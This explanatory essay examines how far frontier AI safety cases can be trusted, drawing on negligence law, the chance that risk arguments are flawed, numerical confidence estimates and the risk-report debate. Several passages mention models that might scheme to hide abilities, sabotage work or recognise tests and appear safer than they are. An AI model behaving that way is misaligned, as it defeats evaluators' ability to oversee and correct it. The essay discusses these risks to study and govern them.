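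These three cases are about which experts a court will hear, whereas *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) was about how careful a company has to be. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed weather reports that would have persuaded a careful captain to take shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but the court still found the tugs unseaworthy because suitable radios were cheap and reliable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that an industry may never set its own tests.

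An AI company therefore couldn't be sure of defending itself by showing that its competitors were equally careless. Suppose that no company asked outsiders to attack its safeguards, and that doing so would have been cheap and would have revealed a fatal weakness. A court could find all of them negligent. Hand later expressed the underlying idea as a formula, in which a precaution is required if

B < P × L

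where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss. For a frontier model, P is often the number nobody can estimate. But the formula can still give a clear answer when a precaution is cheap and the loss would be enormous, even if P is quite uncertain.

*Kumho Tire* and *The T.J. Hooper* together give the best available answer to the worry about self-certification. A field's agreement counts as evidence, but an outsider can reject it after asking how reliable the method is or what reasonable care would have required. The judge needs only the ability to demand reasons that people outside the field can examine, not a standard that stands above every field.

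Courts can apply these rules badly. In 1975 a California court allowed experts to match a suspect's teeth to a bite mark, and many other courts later did the same. In 2016 a council of scientists advising the US president found that examiners couldn't consistently agree even on whether an injury was a human bite. Later judges had often relied on earlier judges' acceptance of the method instead of scientific evidence for it. Some state courts also don't follow *Daubert*. New York still uses *Frye*, and California, where several of the largest AI companies are based, uses a version of it for new scientific methods.

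Courts usually act after someone has been hurt, which is too late for the worst harms from AI. They also tend to put the burden of proof on the person who sues. The families in *Daubert* and *Kumho Tire* lost because their experts couldn't show that their methods were reliable. If nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a model is safe, its developer can't make a sound safety case, but in most negligence suits the same uncertainty would help the developer, unless lawmakers shifted the burden of proof.

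## What may be claimed while a warrant is unsettled?

It may take years to settle which arguments for AI safety are good enough, and companies are releasing models in the meantime. A developer whose warrant is still in dispute has to decide how much to claim, and readers have to decide how much of the claim to believe.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The total risk also includes the cases where the argument has a flaw:

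P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. When the report's figure for P(X | A) is this low, nearly all of the total probability of X can come from the second half of the formula, which covers the case where the argument is unsound. Even a small chance of error therefore limited how far anyone could trust the calculation about igniting the atmosphere.

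The formula also matters when the risks are much higher. Suppose a developer argues that a model won't contribute to a serious attack in the next year because it failed tests of laboratory knowledge. The risk is 0.1% if the warrant holds for this model and 5% if it doesn't, and we are 80% confident that it holds. The total is then

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% = 0.08% + 1% = 1.08%

About 93% of this risk comes from doubt about the warrant. More tests of the same kind might bring the 0.1% down to 0.01%, but the total would still be about 1%. Raising confidence in the warrant from 80% to 90% would nearly halve the total, to 0.59%. A developer in this position should therefore spend its next month checking the warrant instead of repeating the tests.

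When a report gives an extremely low figure for a risk, doubt about its argument raises the overall estimate, because almost any other figure would be higher. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, such doubt can also mean that the risk is lower than stated.

### Where the numbers could come from

Ord and colleagues estimate how often arguments are flawed from how often experts make mistakes elsewhere. One study they cite estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of steps in an argument. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, took about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion. If each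 step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the analysis had about a 0.3% chance of containing one.

None of these rates comes from AI safety cases, so using them requires another warrant, that safety cases go wrong about as often as biomedical papers or prescriptions. They probably go wrong more often, because AI safety lacks the kind of agreement that pharmacists have about correct doses.

The risk if the argument fails is even harder to estimate, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety analysis. People can only observe a universe in which their planet has survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than the analysis assumed. After correcting for this, they estimated an even lower risk, under one in a trillion per year.

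*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme example of the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Human reasoning is far less reliable than that, so we can learn very little about the total risk from this figure.

Rough numbers can still be useful. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on. It argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgements, and that they have no alternative when they must make a choice.

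Ord and colleagues also show how to use the formula without trusting any particular estimate. They start from the risk people would accept and work out how reliable the argument would have to be. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched had a yearly risk limit of one in ten million. If the risk were 5% whenever the warrant failed, the chance that the warrant was wrong could be no more than two in a million. Changing the 5% to 0.5% raises that maximum only to two in 100,000. No warrant in AI safety is close to reliable enough to meet either maximum, which is clear even without a precise estimate.

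### Putting numbers on a safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in part of a safety case about cyberattacks, the claim that the developer would detect any new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim depended on three smaller ones: monitoring would detect the attack within a day, staff would revise the safety case within five days, and the company would shut the model down within one more day.

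They wrote the warrants as separate clauses. One was that the three activities follow each other without delay. Each smaller claim also had a clause about its evidence, for example that a rehearsal of the shutdown was representative of a real one. This gave seven elements to estimate, three for evidence and four for warrants.

For illustration, they assigned the evidence probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and the warrants 80%, 90%, 70% and 80%. Multiplying all seven gives about 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gives zero. Even with perfect evidence, the four warrants would limit the product to about 40%. To reach 95% overall, each of the seven elements would need about 99.3%, and these seven were only a small fragment of the full case.

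Barrett and colleagues also tried a new way of getting such probabilities, based on the Delphi method. In that method, experts make estimates, see a summary of one another's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. They first tested this panel on 100 forecasting questions that people had posted after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were closer to how often the events happened than those of the human forecasters on the website Metaculus.

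The panel then estimated how likely various objections to the cyber case were to succeed. It gave 67% to the objection that developers have reasons not to shut a model down, and 19% to the objection that models might scheme to hide their abilities from extra training. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but 50 copies of one model can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The forecasting questions also had definite answers, whereas it may never become clear whether some of these objections were correct.

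Another problem with multiplication is that it treats the elements as independent. The same team and budget might support both monitoring and shutdown, so both could fail together. Each extra claim also lowers the result, so a thorough safety case can score worse than a careless one. Experts can adjust the numbers to correct for this, but then the result depends on their judgement again.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that the numbers are useful for comparisons but not for deciding whether a model is safe enough. In their example, answering the objection to the monitoring evidence would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while answering the objection to the shutdown rehearsal would raise it only to 20%, which helps in deciding what to investigate next. Their review of DeepMind's scheming case was similar. Two members of the team formally weighed its evidence and found the exercise valuable,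 but the resulting numbers were of little direct use.

### Five ways to claim less

A developer that can't establish its warrant could still say several things about the model that failed the laboratory tests.

| Response | How the claim might read |
|---|---|
| A weaker qualifier | "The chance that this model contributes to a serious attack within a year is roughly 1%." |
| A conditional claim | "If failing these tests means that a model can't help an amateur, the chance is about 0.1%." |
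| A second argument | "Even if the tests missed something, our safeguards would stop an attacker." |
| A limit on time or use | "Vetted laboratories may presumably use this model safely until March." |
| A refusal | "We can't show that this model is safe." |

The weaker qualifier is honest if it includes doubt about the warrant. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* contrasts a strong claim that deserves little confidence, such as "this model poses no cyber risk", with a claim that harm above a certain size is no more likely than a stated figure, such as 1%. The second claim may deserve more confidence, and the developer has to argue for the figure. The drawback is that the public may not accept a risk as high as 1%, but in that case it ought to know about the risk.

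A conditional claim can be completely accurate because it leaves the disputed part open. But nobody can release a model conditionally, so whoever approves the release still has to judge whether the condition is true. The "if" is also easy to lose when someone summarises the claim for an executive or a newspaper, so conditional claims suit technical reports much better than public statements.

Adding a second argument is the only one of the five that can lower the total risk without changing what the developer does with the model. Suppose we are also 80% confident in the warrant about safeguards, and the risk stays at 0.1% as long as either warrant holds. If the two fail independently, both fail 4% of the time, and the total risk falls from 1.08% to about 0.3%. If the second fails in half the cases where the first does, the total risk is about 0.6%.

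Steven Giddings and Mangano used this approach in 2008 to argue that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless. Each of their arguments covers a case where the earlier ones fail. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they lasted but kept their electric charge, the ones that cosmic rays already make would be just as dangerous, and the Earth has survived those. If they lasted and lost their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

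Anthropic hoped to do something similar in its 2025 report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. Sam Bowman of Anthropic explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) that the company planned to argue separately that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe, that it wouldn't try, and that the company would stop it if it tried. None of these arguments was strong enough. Without monitoring, models could already do a lot of harm. Their behaviour was mostly reassuring, but Anthropic couldn't rule out rare lapses, and it lacked some of the infrastructure needed to show it would catch them. Anthropic instead listed nine routes to catastrophe and combined a few dozen smaller claims to argue that each route was unlikely.

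Even three strong arguments might not have been independent, because a model that recognises tests could make both its abilities and its intentions look safer than they are.

A time limit reduces risk less than it seems to. If the 1.08% is spread evenly over the year, a three-month claim covers a risk of 0.27%. But four such claims in a row cover the same 1.08%, unless the developer learns something in between. The limit is valuable if the developer collects evidence that could show the warrant is false, and withdraws the model if it does. DeepMind's policy relies on the assumption that if a model stays below an alert threshold, other models built before the next round of testing won't reach the dangerous level. That assumption is itself a warrant, and faster progress makes it less reliable.

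Some harms can also continue after a safety claim is withdrawn. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional company that uses an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. Taking the agent offline doesn't remove its code from robots the company has already shipped. The company could more easily argue that its own use of the model was safe if the developer supplied a safety case for the model, which frontier developers currently don't do.

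Declining to claim that a model is safe is often the most accurate response. It means that the evidence is insufficient to show the model is safe, not that the model is dangerous. OpenAI said roughly this about Astra's cyber capabilities. A developer can admit this and still release the model, but it then needs to explain why the benefits or other safeguards justify the release.

### Should companies write safety cases now?

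Ryan Greenblatt doubts that companies will produce safety cases that hold up against the risks he worries about most, and he expects them to carry on even if they can't. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he therefore recommends that they publish risk reports instead. A risk report would collect all the significant evidence about present and near-future risks, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff and dangers that the company can't rule out. Outside experts would review it and comment on any redactions. The report wouldn't have to conclude how high the risk is.

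Greenblatt's best argument is that people disagree deeply about the risks from powerful AI. In Toulmin's terms, readers who reject a company's warrant get little from a safety case built on it, but they can apply their own warrants to a full report of the data. METR did much the same when it accepted one of Anthropic's conclusions without accepting the argument for it. Greenblatt's worry about biased researchers also becomes more serious if the release will go ahead anyway and the document mainly makes the company look good.

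Greenblatt states the main objection to his own proposal, which is that developers should bear the burden of proof and that companies can hide unfavourable evidence or avoid looking for it. If the evidence is sparse, "the company can't show that its model is safe" sounds like a reason to stop, while "nobody has compelling evidence of danger" sounds like permission to continue. He agrees about the burden of proof, but he expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones and doubts that pointing out their flaws would lead to strong action.

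Defenders of safety cases want companies to practise before the stakes get higher. Buhl and colleagues recommended in 2024 that developers start writing and sharing safety cases, build up the staff and procedures to review them, and commit to using them in future release decisions. The best argument for safety cases is still that writing the reasoning down exposes its assumptions. Bowman says that while Anthropic was preparing its sabotage report, it found that a file-permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered to two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe. A list of test results might not have revealed this, because the problem's importance only became clear once someone asked how the model could do harm and what would stop it.

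The work took about six months and involved talking to hundreds of people. Anthropic had released the model in May 2025 and published the report that autumn, so the argument came too late to inform the release, though it could still guide later safeguards.

The defenders' argument also depends on people doing the reasoning. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that if staff are rushed and AI writes the documents, a coherent safety case may no longer show that anyone understands the system. They suggest that the decision-maker should have to explain the case, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge the argument and list what they don't understand. They have designed tests of these abilities but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

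The two proposals overlap a good deal in practice. Anthropic called its document a risk report because "safety case" suggested more rigour than the field has, but it still argued that the risk was very low. Greenblatt would let companies include a safety case in a risk report for reviewers to criticise, and he wants them to say when they can no longer make a convincing one. He also accepts that someone has to interpret the evidence to decide what is important enough to report. Interpreting it requires warrants, which outsiders can challenge more easily if the company writes them down.

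The best arrangement for now is probably a risk report that includes an attempted safety case. Readers would get the evidence even if the argument failed, and the company would have to state the rules it was relying on. Anthropic moved towards risk reports in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy to require them for all its deployed models. Williams and Freund welcome the added transparency, but the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Outside reviewers therefore need enough access to find evidence the company left out.
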